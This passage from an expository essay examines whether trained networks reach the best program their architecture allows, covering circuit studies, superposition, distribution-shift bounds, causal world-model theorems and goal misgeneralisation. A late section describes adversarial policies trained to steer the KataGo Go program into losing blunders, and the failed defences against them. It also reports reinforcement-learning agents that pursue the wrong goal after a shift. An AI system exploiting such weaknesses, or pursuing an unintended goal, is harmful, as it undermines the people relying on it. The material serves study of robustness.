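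The studies disagree about how the parts fit together. In the bag of heuristics, many rules add to the scores independently, while in the Clock a sequence of steps computes the sum. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both studies, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement. The evidence doesn't show which is right, because each description leaves out some of the behaviour. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons with their formulas, they recovered about 75% of the performance those neurons contributed. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

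Whatever its method, GPT-J doesn't add as well as its architecture allows. Each layer has 16,384 neurons, so a designer could in principle give each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers its own neuron. If these sums were the whole task environment, GPT-J's shortfall would be about 19.5 percentage points. But they are a tiny part of ordinary text, and neurons used to store them would be less available for anything else. The shortfall on the text GPT-J trained on could be much smaller or larger.

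### More features than units

In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has units by representing each feature as a pattern of activity across several shared units.

For example, two units can hold three features if each feature is a direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two. When only the first feature is active, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along either of the other two gives −0.5. A unit that turns negative numbers into 0 removes the error. But if the first two features are active together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

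Computing with features in this form takes more room than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that, for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m weights. One such problem is to determine, for many pairs of features, whether both are active. They also constructed networks for it that need about the minimum number of neurons and m log² m weights. For a million features, if we ignore constant factors and use logarithms to base 2, this gives:

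| | Neurons | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower bound | 4,500 | 20 million |
| Known construction | 4,500 | 400 million |

With one neuron per feature, the network would need a million neurons. The lower bound also limits how far an engineer can prune a network or distil it into a smaller one without losing some of its computations.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) concludes from this work that models probably face strong pressure to fit their computations into as few neurons as possible. The paper's own small model, built to study a similar problem, has few neurons but many weights, so it is far from the theoretical limits.

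Superposition in a trained network is evidence that units are scarce and that training has found a way to share them, but not that the network shares them as well as possible. The theorems are about the number of neurons and weights for particular computations, and nobody knows which features would give a language model its lowest loss. Sharing also causes errors, as the example with two units showed. Accepting those errors may be worthwhile on this machine, even though a network with more units could avoid them.

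### Looking ahead in a single pass

A network with a fixed running time can do more than react immediately. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose neural network normally proposes moves as part of a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues examined what this network does in one pass, without the search. They chose tactical puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves.

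"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports that a chess network internally represents some of the later moves in a line of play. Altering the network's activity on a single square had an especially large effect on its chosen move when a future move would land on that square. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play. The paper doesn't test whether the network compares several lines, as a search program would, and it doesn't identify the exact algorithm.

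*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to several lines of play and found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far the network looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

Gradient descent can therefore find a program with some of the properties of a search, even when the layout has no built-in search procedure. We can't infer that the search is as good as it could be. The number of layers limits its depth, and the network also relies on other methods. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" and attributes the loss to learned priors that override look-ahead. Such a prior lowers the score on these puzzles but could still raise the average score if it prevents more mistakes elsewhere.

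### Messy mechanisms

Finding a bag of overlapping rules instead of schoolbook addition does not by itself show that gradient descent missed the best program. Schoolbook addition works for numbers of any length, but it goes through the digits one by one. The models in these studies read a number such as 226 as a single token and have only one pass to answer. Nikankin and colleagues point out that a model with a separate token for each digit might work differently.

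Russell and Subramanian thought that optimal designs might have arcane details, and the best program for the coin predictor that could store only one toss was a crude rule. An untidy mechanism may therefore still be the best program for its machine. Showing that training fell short requires finding a better program for the same machine, as with the retrained or hand-set weights described earlier.

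A mechanism can also look untidy because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo a prime number turn multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. In terms of these exponents, the networks use only a few frequencies, as networks do for modular addition. The usual Fourier analysis had made them seem to use every frequency at once.

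Recent methods measure the size of circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) scores a circuit on how closely it reproduces the model's output, whether it works alone, whether the model fails without it, and what fraction of the model's connections it uses. All 75 circuits in the study did better than 100 random sets of connections of the same size. But a circuit with 2% of the connections could be twice as large as necessary, because the fraction is relative to the whole model, not to the smallest circuit that could do the task.

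*MINAR* (2026) makes that second comparison for a network trained to find shortest routes by the Bellman–Ford method, which repeatedly improves its estimate of the distance to each point. For example, if one station is 4 minutes from the start and a second is 3 minutes from the first, the second is at most 7 minutes from the start. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the best circuit for this network needs only 10 weights. Nearly all the search methods in *MINAR* found exactly that circuit among the trained network's 18,240 connections. Removing it raised the network's loss from about 0.05 to more than 21,000.

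The ten-weight circuit on its own had a slightly lower loss than the whole network. If removing the other connections is equivalent to setting their weights to zero, the trained weights were slightly worse than the best possible weights, even though training had found the best algorithm. This comparison was possible because someone already knew the smallest circuit for the task. Nobody has worked out the smallest circuit for addition in a language model, where the same units are also used for other tasks.

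## Theory of distribution shift: optimal for which environment

Russell and Subramanian define bounded optimality for a particular machine and a particular task environment, so a network whose weights are optimal in one environment can do badly in another. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training distribution and the situations in which people use the network. Those situations may be of a new kind, or they may be familiar ones in different proportions.

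### A change in the mix of cases

Suppose a machine can run only two programs, a specialist S and a generalist G, and the score is the share of correct answers.

| Program | Common cases | Rare cases | Score with 95% common cases | Score with 50% common cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.951 | 0.690 |
| G | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.930 | 0.930 |

S is bounded-optimal when common cases make up 95% of the mix, but has a shortfall of 0.24 when they make up half. Perfect training on the original mix would still return S, so the shortfall isn't a training error, and more data from that mix wouldn't fix it. S remains the better program as long as common cases make up more than about 91.4% of the mix.

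S's score drops by 0.261, slightly more than its new shortfall, because the best score available on the machine also drops by 0.021, from 0.951 to 0.930.

### Three causes of failure

In this example, the network falls short because the optimum has moved. A shortfall after a shift can also have two other causes.

Several programs may score equally well on the training distribution. Suppose training contains only common cases, and the machine can also run a program T that scores 0.98 on common cases and 0.90 on rare ones. S and T are equally good in training, but when common and rare cases are equally frequent, T scores 0.94 and S scores 0.69.

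The trained program may also have fallen short before the shift. Suppose the machine can run a program H that scores 0.98 on common cases and 0.93 on rare ones. On the original mix, H scores 0.9775, so S already had a shortfall of 0.0265. With equal shares of common and rare cases, the same fault produces a shortfall of 0.265, ten times as large, because rare cases are ten times as frequent.

An engineer can look for the cause by retraining the same layout on the new mix and, if the new weights do better there, testing them on the old mix. If they score lower than the old weights did, that suggests the optimum has moved. An equal score suggests that the two sets of weights tie for best on the old mix, and a higher score shows that the old weights were never optimal for it. A lower score is the hardest to interpret, because the retraining may have missed weights that do better on both mixes.

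### What decides a tie

Programs that tie for best on the training distribution are all bounded-optimal for it, so which one we get depends on the training method. Suppose a network predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two clues, x₁ and x₂, that always agree in training. The training examples are (1, 3) with answer 1 and (−1, −3) with answer −1. Any weights that satisfy w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit both examples. As in the earlier two-weight example, gradient descent from (0, 0) changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so it ends at (0.1, 0.3).

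Now suppose the clues disagree, as in the input (1, −3). The network outputs 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which has the sign of the second clue. If the correct answer still depends on the first clue, the network gets the sign wrong every time, while the weights (1, 0) would be perfect. The network relies more on the second clue only because someone recorded that clue in larger numbers.

Gradient descent also tends to favour simple functions, partly because it learns them first. Suppose that, in training, the label always matches one input and also the parity of three others. Gradient descent learns the single input first, as it does with the staircase targets. Once the predictions are right, the loss has almost no slope left for learning the parity. Accuracy then stays at 100% if the label later follows the single input, but can fall to 50% if it follows only the parity.

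A penalty on large weights can also decide between programs that do equally well in training. This happened when Varma and colleagues took a network that added perfectly and trained it further on a few sums, after which it lost its general method.

### How much a shift can cost

A simple bound covers shifts that change only how often cases occur. Let ℓ(e) be a program's loss on case e, and suppose no loss is negative. If the new probability p′(e) is at most κ times the old probability p(e) for every case, then

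new expected loss = sum of p′(e) × ℓ(e) ≤ κ × sum of p(e) × ℓ(e) = κ × old expected loss.

In the two-program example, rare cases become ten times as likely, so κ = 10. S originally gets 4.9% of cases wrong, so its new error is at most 49%, and the actual figure is 31%. For G, the bound is 70% and the actual error is 7%.

A program can reach the bound exactly. Li and Teng's predictor does so if every sequence begins with the rare opening on which it fails. κ is then 1,000, and the added loss rises by that factor, from 0.01 to 10 bits.

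For a case that never occurred in training, κ is infinite and the bound is useless. The bound also limits loss, not shortfall. S had zero shortfall on the original mix and 0.24 on the new one, so no multiple of the original shortfall can bound the new one.

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a different bound, which can cover entirely new cases. For a program chosen from some family, such as all the programs on one machine, and questions with two possible answers,

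new error ≤ old error + d + λ.

Here d is the largest change between the two environments in how often a pair of programs from the family disagrees. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that a single program in the family can achieve.

For the machine with only S and G, λ is G's combined error, 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14. If S fails on every rare case that G fails on, and G fails on every common case that S fails on, the two programs disagree on 7.4% of the old mix and 29% of the new one, so d is 0.216. The bound on S's new error is 0.049 + 0.216 + 0.14 = 0.405, compared with an actual error of 0.31.

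A small machine may have no program that does well in both environments. If we replace G with a program that scores 0.40 on common cases and 0.98 on rare ones, λ rises to 0.359. A larger machine can lower λ, but it also has more pairs of programs that agree on the old cases and disagree on the new ones, which can raise d. An engineer can estimate d from new inputs without the right answers, but needs some of those answers to estimate λ.

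### What an agent needs to know to cope with many shifts

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with a large set of shifts must have learned an approximate *causal model*. Such a model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict the effect of an *intervention*, an outside change such as forcing a variable to take a certain value. Correlations usually aren't enough for this. If two symptoms occur together in medical records, for example, either one could be causing the other, and the two possibilities imply different results if a drug removes one symptom.

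The theorem uses *regret*, the amount by which the expected score of the agent's policy falls short of that of the best possible policy. If the agent has no regret under any mixture of *local interventions*, which change a variable's value without reference to other variables, its choices determine the causal model of everything that influences the score. If its regret is at most δ, its choices determine an approximate model. For small δ, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the model may lack weak causal links.

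An example shows how choices can reveal a probability. An agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, which gains 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it stays dry. We want to know p, the probability of rain if someone forces the sky to be cloudy. We announce that someone will force clouds with probability q, and otherwise force dry weather. Carrying the umbrella then has an expected gain of

q × (2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1.

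The best agent starts carrying the umbrella when q passes 1/(2p). If it switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8. An agent with regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between about 0.594 and 0.656, so we would estimate p to be between 0.76 and 0.84. Repeating the procedure with clouds forced away would show whether clouds affect rain.

The proof requires several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that influence its score, as in prediction tasks.
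- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The variables in the model include all common causes, and each has finitely many values.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.

The result also excludes a few finely balanced environments. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the restriction on the agent's influence, so its version of the result covers agents such as robots that move and use tools.

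*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* objects that real agents don't receive a description of each intervention and have to detect changes through their senses. One of the theorem's authors replied that coping with an unknown shift is strictly harder, so an agent that can do it must also have learned a causal model. The reply is correct, but perhaps few agents can cope with unknown shifts. For example, if the umbrella agent can't tell forced rain from forced dry weather, every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of the two.

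The same critique argues that "world model" is a misleading name for the result. The theorem shows that an outsider could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, using variables the outsider selected, but not that the agent contains a separate model and uses it. A large enough table of good policies, one for each of many interventions, would also satisfy the theorem.

The main difficulty for bounded optimality is that regret compares the agent with the best policy of any kind, while shortfall compares it with the best program its machine can run. If the machine is too small to hold a good enough causal model, its bounded-optimal program has high regret on some of these shifts, so the theorem doesn't apply to that program.

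The theorem implies a limit on training. If the training data is compatible with two causal models that call for different behaviour after a shift, no optimiser can guarantee low regret under both, and more data from the same distribution won't help. Richens and Everitt note, though, that even unlabelled examples from the new environment can sometimes identify the right model.

### New goals in the same environment

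Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that face new goals while the environment stays the same. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine the probability P of every transition from one state to another under each action, with an error of at most

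√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.106. Quadrupling the number of steps roughly halves this bound.

In the proof, the agent bets on how its environment will behave. Suppose a robot must push a stiff door ten times and can aim for either "at most k openings" or "more than k openings". If an optimal robot chooses "more than 6" when k is 6 and "at most 7" when k is 7, each push opens the door with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow this range.

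An agent that only pursues one-step goals doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues proved that even optimal behaviour on these goals isn't enough to infer a useful bound on any transition probability. The agent can choose the better of two actions without knowing how likely either is to succeed.

The theorem assumes that the agent acts without randomness and sees the full state of a finite environment, which has fixed transition probabilities and lets the agent get from any state to any other. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, later extended the result to agents that act randomly or see only part of the state, although the version for random agents requires δ to be below 1/2. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the limit on every goal with a limit on average regret. Nayebi also warns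 that, if the agent sees only part of the state, low regret doesn't identify the hidden transition probabilities without further assumptions, though the agent's memory must still distinguish between histories that call for clearly different bets.

Requiring competence on every goal may be too strict. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if a non-optimal agent acts deterministically on the current state alone, then for any failure limit δ below 1, it will exceed that limit on some sufficiently long goal. Small disadvantages can compound, so an agent that succeeds 99% as often as the best one at each step succeeds only about half as often over 69 steps. This result doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which fixes the maximum length of a goal, but that theorem guarantees high accuracy only for long goals.

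Experiments by Richens and colleagues suggest the conclusion can hold even when this condition fails. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some goals of every length tested. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, as long as the agents did well on average.

Lu and colleagues instead test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. For P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, their error bound is about 0.043, compared with 0.106. Their procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent understands a known transition but can't discover an unknown one. An agent could pass this test for the doors it uses and know nothing about the others.

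These results about new goals don't guarantee that an agent can handle changed transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. For example, an agent that knows how temperature and pressure will change together after each action can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction if someone starts to control the pressure separately.

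### Choosing a program for several environments

One remedy is to define the task environment to include possible shifts from the beginning. Suppose the designer expects the usual 95% mix but assigns probability r to common and rare cases being equally frequent. S's expected score is then 0.951 − 0.261r, so G becomes the better choice once r exceeds about 8%. If the shift never comes, G scores 0.021 lower than S.

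A program may do better if it can work out which environment it is in. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes planning with a joint belief about the current state and the environment. In our example, suppose the machine has room for both S and G, and the agent finds out whether a case was rare only after answering. The agent initially assigns a 2% probability to the shifted mix. One rare case multiplies the odds of a shift by 0.5/0.05 = 10 and raises the probability to 17%, so the agent switches to G. Two common cases then lower it to about 5%, and the agent switches back to S.

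Another remedy is to score each program by its worst result in any of the environments. G's worst score is 0.93 and S's is 0.69, so G wins even if the shift is extremely unlikely. But the result depends on which shifts the designer includes. If any individual case may become up to ten times as likely, the worst shift for a program makes all its failures ten times as likely. S fails on 4.9% of the original cases and G on 7%, so their worst errors are 0.49 and 0.70, and S wins.

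Worst-case scoring can also sacrifice too much everyday performance. If S and G both score 0.4 in one conceivable environment, a program that scores 0.5 everywhere has the best worst-case score, although it is much worse than either in ordinary use.

### Learning after training

An agent can also keep learning while people use it. Russell's example is an agent that relearns its rules each winter and summer. Suppose its machine has room for only one season's rules. Relearning takes ten days, during which the agent scores 0.50, and afterwards it scores 0.95. Over a season of 182 days it averages 0.925, which is better than a fixed compromise that scores 0.85 all year. If the seasons lasted only 20 days, relearning would average 0.725 and the compromise would be better. The two are equal when a season lasts 45 days, and relearning is better for any longer season.

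If the task environment is the whole year, the relearning agent can be bounded-optimal even though its rules keep changing. This drops the assumption of unchanging episodes in Russell and Subramanian's learning theorem, but it also loses the theorem's guarantee.

Russell argued that spending a constant share of an agent's computation on learning does no harm by the standard of asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows the agent a faster machine. If learning takes 20% of the operations, a machine 1.25 times as fast leaves as many for acting as there were before. On the actual machine, losing the 20% may still matter, for example if it makes the agent miss a deadline.

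But extra speed doesn't give an agent more experience. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent in a domain it couldn't model beforehand can learn only as fast as it can interact with that domain. Relearning the winter rules may take ten days of winter weather, however fast the machine is.

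## Observed behaviour of trained networks under distribution shift

A network may do poorly after a shift because the best program has changed, because training picked the wrong one of several programs that did equally well on the training data, or because the network wasn't the best program even before the shift. Its score alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes, but experimenters can partly separate them, for example by training the same architecture many times or by adding a few of the new cases to the training data.

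### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different programs that score about equally well on new data from the training distribution. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed, and tested the resulting networks on the standard photographs, on heavily altered copies, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings.

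| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' scores varied over twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on standard ones, and a network's standard score hardly predicted its score on the altered copies. This is good evidence that training can produce different networks that do about equally well on standard photographs, and that the random seed determines which one results.

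The tie explains only a small part of the lost accuracy. Pixelation lowered accuracy by 56 points on average, while networks trained from different seeds typically differed by two or three. Some of the loss is unavoidable because pixelation removes detail, and the rest must come from something all fifty networks shared, such as their training photographs. A newer training recipe also reaches about 80% with the same layout, around four points higher than all fifty networks scored on unaltered photographs.

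The same thing happens with models built for clinics. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, varying only the random start of the last training stage. On photographs from a camera type absent from training, the copies differed more than on the ordinary test set. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera, so a clinic with that camera couldn't have used the ordinary test to choose between them. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied more within some skin types than overall, but the variation looked like more than chance for only one type, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

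They contrast these cases with a skin-lesion classifier from earlier work by Winkler and colleagues, which relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink was informative in the training data, so the best program for that data would use it. If a clinic runs the classifier before a doctor has marked anything, a different program is best.

### Agents that pursue the wrong object

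A reinforcement-learning agent can keep its skills after a distribution shift but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

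Running to the end and running to the coin earn the same reward in training, so the two behaviours tie. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. The coin is worth 10 points, so an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.2 points per level on average, and in this game that small difference was enough to break the tie.

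In a maze game, agents trained with a piece of cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. These agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large, although the corner no longer marked the cheese's exact location. If the detour reduced their reward, they were already earning slightly less than they could have in training.

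In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training determines which choice is right, so one can't call this a failure until the designer specifies whether colour or shape matters.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a different remedy, which is to minimise the agent's worst expected regret. Ordinary training maximises the average score, so a mistake that matters in one level out of a thousand has little effect. Under the regret objective, an agent that ignores the coin does badly no matter how rare the levels that reveal the mistake are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average, but not when it approximately minimises the worst regret. In simple grid worlds, agents trained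 on randomly varied levels still pursued the wrong goal, and agents trained with current regret-based methods did so less. Those methods didn't always find the minimax-regret policy, so the theorem doesn't cover every agent they produce.

### Common and rare versions of a task

Some tasks appear far more often than others in the text used to train language models. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared common tasks with rare ones that should be no harder. One test was decoding a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. All 25 possible shifts require the same kind of counting, but shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in C4, a public collection of web text. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2.

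| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Acronym from first letters | 76% | Acronym from second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable word sequences.

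A change in which program is optimal can explain this second effect. Suppose a network can't decode a cipher exactly, and the letters of one word fit "bold" four times as well as "cold". If "cold" is a hundred times as likely in that sentence in ordinary text, the combined odds favour "cold" by 25 to 1, so it is the best guess. In a test where both words are equally likely, the best guess is "bold". A network that could decode exactly wouldn't need to guess, so this explanation applies only if the machine's limits prevent exact decoding.

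The failure on rare shifts is harder to classify. If a general decoding method would take up capacity that the network needs for more common text, then the change in inputs has changed which program is best. If the same layout could have decoded every shift without getting worse at anything else, GPT-4 already fell short of the best program for its training text, but only slightly, because such ciphers are so rare there. Retraining the same layout with more ciphers could help decide between these explanations.

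McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to write out its reasoning. Its accuracy on second-letter acronyms was 99.9%. Most of the accuracy differences between common and rare tasks disappeared, but they returned when the tasks got harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used far more tokens on rare ciphers and second-letter acronyms than on the common versions, even where its accuracy was the same.

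Because o1 can write down intermediate results, it runs on a different machine from a model that answers at once. Its success doesn't show that different weights would have improved GPT-4's immediate answers. Both models are several generations old, so the percentages don't describe current systems.

### New combinations of familiar steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that written reasoning works only near the training distribution, even though it might be expected to help a network with new problems by dividing them into familiar steps. They trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters, using two operations. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to write the result of the first operation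 before giving the final answer.

The models got the entire chain right every time on combinations they had trained on. When they were trained on three of the four pairs of operations and tested on the fourth, moving the first letter twice, they got the entire chain right in 0.01% of cases, because the answer was almost always wrong even though the written step was always correct.

In another test, models that had learned two operations in one order had to apply them in the other. They wrote the wrong intermediate step every time but always gave the right answer, because the order of these operations doesn't affect the result. Their measured performance therefore depends on what the designer scores: they would get full marks if only the answer counted, but zero if the whole chain had to be correct.

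The failure on the fourth pair seems to come from a tie between two programs that do equally well in training, one that stores three combined operations and one that carries out any two in sequence. As with the coin, little new data was needed to break the tie. Zhao and colleagues found that further training with about 0.015% of unseen combinations was generally enough for the models to handle them.

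In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that following a fixed sequence of operations is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and changing direction. He also thinks a model with about 600,000 weights is too small to support general conclusions, and notes that the paper doesn't compare its models with people, who also struggle outside their own fields. The revised paper partly addresses the objection about size by including models of up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch and reporting similar trends in two existing models of 8 and 14 billion weights after fine-tuning. Bounded optimality doesn't require deciding what counts as real reasoning, but the first objection still limits how far the paper's result applies.

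Zhao and colleagues support their view with a bound. If losses lie between 0 and B, then, apart from a term for the limited sample,

new loss ≤ training loss + 2B × Δ,

where Δ is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. For combinations that never occur in training, Δ is 1, and the bound permits a loss of 2B, which is more than the maximum. It therefore allows the models to fail on new combinations but doesn't predict that they will.

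In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) report a much better result with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on sequences of three operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates, and tested it on longer sequences.

| Operations in the test | With written steps | Without |
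| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 99.3% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 30.2% |
| 7 | 88.9% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 5.1% |

This is possible, according to their theory, because a new sequence can consist entirely of familiar steps. If each step goes wrong in 1% of cases, nine steps go wrong in at most 9%. If steps stayed equally reliable in longer sequences, a model that gets 99.3% of three-step sequences right would get about 98% of nine-step ones right, and the results are somewhat worse than that. The steps probably become less familiar as the sequence grows, because the model also writes a list of the remaining operations, and a list of nine is longer than any in its training data. In a related set of tests, average accuracy on seven-step sequences fell from 85% to 68% when the written steps left out the remaining operations and the current input.

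Differences between the two studies could explain their results. Zhao and colleagues' main models started from random weights and trained on at most three pairs of operations, which they could easily store. Liang and colleagues started from a model with broad earlier training and used five operations. These can form 125 three-step sequences if operations can repeat, which makes storing every sequence a worse strategy than learning the steps. The effect of written steps also depends on the task. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), written steps raised accuracy on a new kind of sorting problem from 18% to 92%, but on another task models failed outside the training distribution with or without them.

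Reinforcement learning has produced similarly mixed results. Models in *OMEGA* (2025) learned separate mathematical skills well but almost always failed on problems that required combining two of them. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five subproblems, but only if the model had already trained on two-part chains. Otherwise it had no effect, even though the model could solve each part. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine existing skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also saw skills carry over. Models trained to combine given numbers to reach a target learned to solve larger puzzles and build expressions of unfamiliar shapes, though some shapes remained difficult.

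A network that recombines its trained skills well may still fail at a task that requires an operation never included in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found only weak transfer from basic skills to a task that also required dividing points along a chosen dimension.

### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, trained opponents specifically to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though they were not good at Go. They won by steering KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders. Human experts could learn to use the same method, which also worked against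 other strong Go programs.

Such positions may have been too rare in training to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that one self-play game in 100,000 reaches one, and that KataGo then always loses a game it could have won. Correcting the fault would add only 0.00001 wins per game on the training distribution, but one win per game against an opponent who reaches such a position every time. KataGo could thus already have had a shortfall that was negligible in training but enormous against this opponent. If the positions never occurred in training, programs with and without the fault would have performed equally well there. We can't infer from the win rate how often self-play actually reached these positions.

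The rarity of such positions in training isn't the whole explanation, because programs trained on many of them still failed. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against their attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations of the same *cyclic* attack. Either the programs didn't learn a general defence from the examples, or a general defence is hard for these machines to run.

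A new attacker also changes the task environment after the defender's weights are fixed, so a program could be the best against every attacker known so far and still lose to the next. The player who memorises one opening has the same problem against an opponent who knows which one it is. Calling KataGo's remaining weakness a shortfall against *all* opponents would require showing that its machine can run a program that no such attacker beats. The failed defences don't settle whether it can.

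### When both scores rise together

For many ordinary shifts, however, models that do better on the original data also do better on the shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation between the two accuracies across different architectures, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. The correlation held for new versions of two standard photo collections, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task about the position of objects.

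The correlation suggests that, for these shifts, much of what reduces a network's error on the original data also helps on the new data. If the optimum had moved far, fitting the training distribution more closely should often have worsened performance on the shifted data. The shift can still be harmful, because all the networks can lose accuracy while keeping the same ranking.

D'Amour and colleagues' results fit this pattern when the networks differ greatly. They tested both ResNet-50 and BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million images. BiT scored 86.2% on standard photographs and 52.0% on ObjectNet, while ResNet-50 scored 75.9% and 25.9%. Among the fifty copies of ResNet-50, standard scores were almost identical and were little help in predicting accuracy on ObjectNet. A ten-point difference in standard scores can therefore help predict which network will do better on ObjectNet,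 even though a difference of a tenth of a point doesn't.

Broad training can also include examples that would otherwise count as a shift, such as snowy or blurred photographs, so that the network learns how to treat them. The comparison with BiT doesn't measure this effect separately, because BiT is also larger than ResNet-50. Even with BiT's broader training, the seed still affected results under shift. On photographs with changed contrast, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.9 points for BiT and 0.8 for ResNet-50.

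Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial alterations of small photographs and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images. The correlation also fails when a shift separates two clues that always agreed in training. In CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so every agent that reached the end could have a perfect training score, whether or not it would follow the coin elsewhere.

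### Unpublished training data

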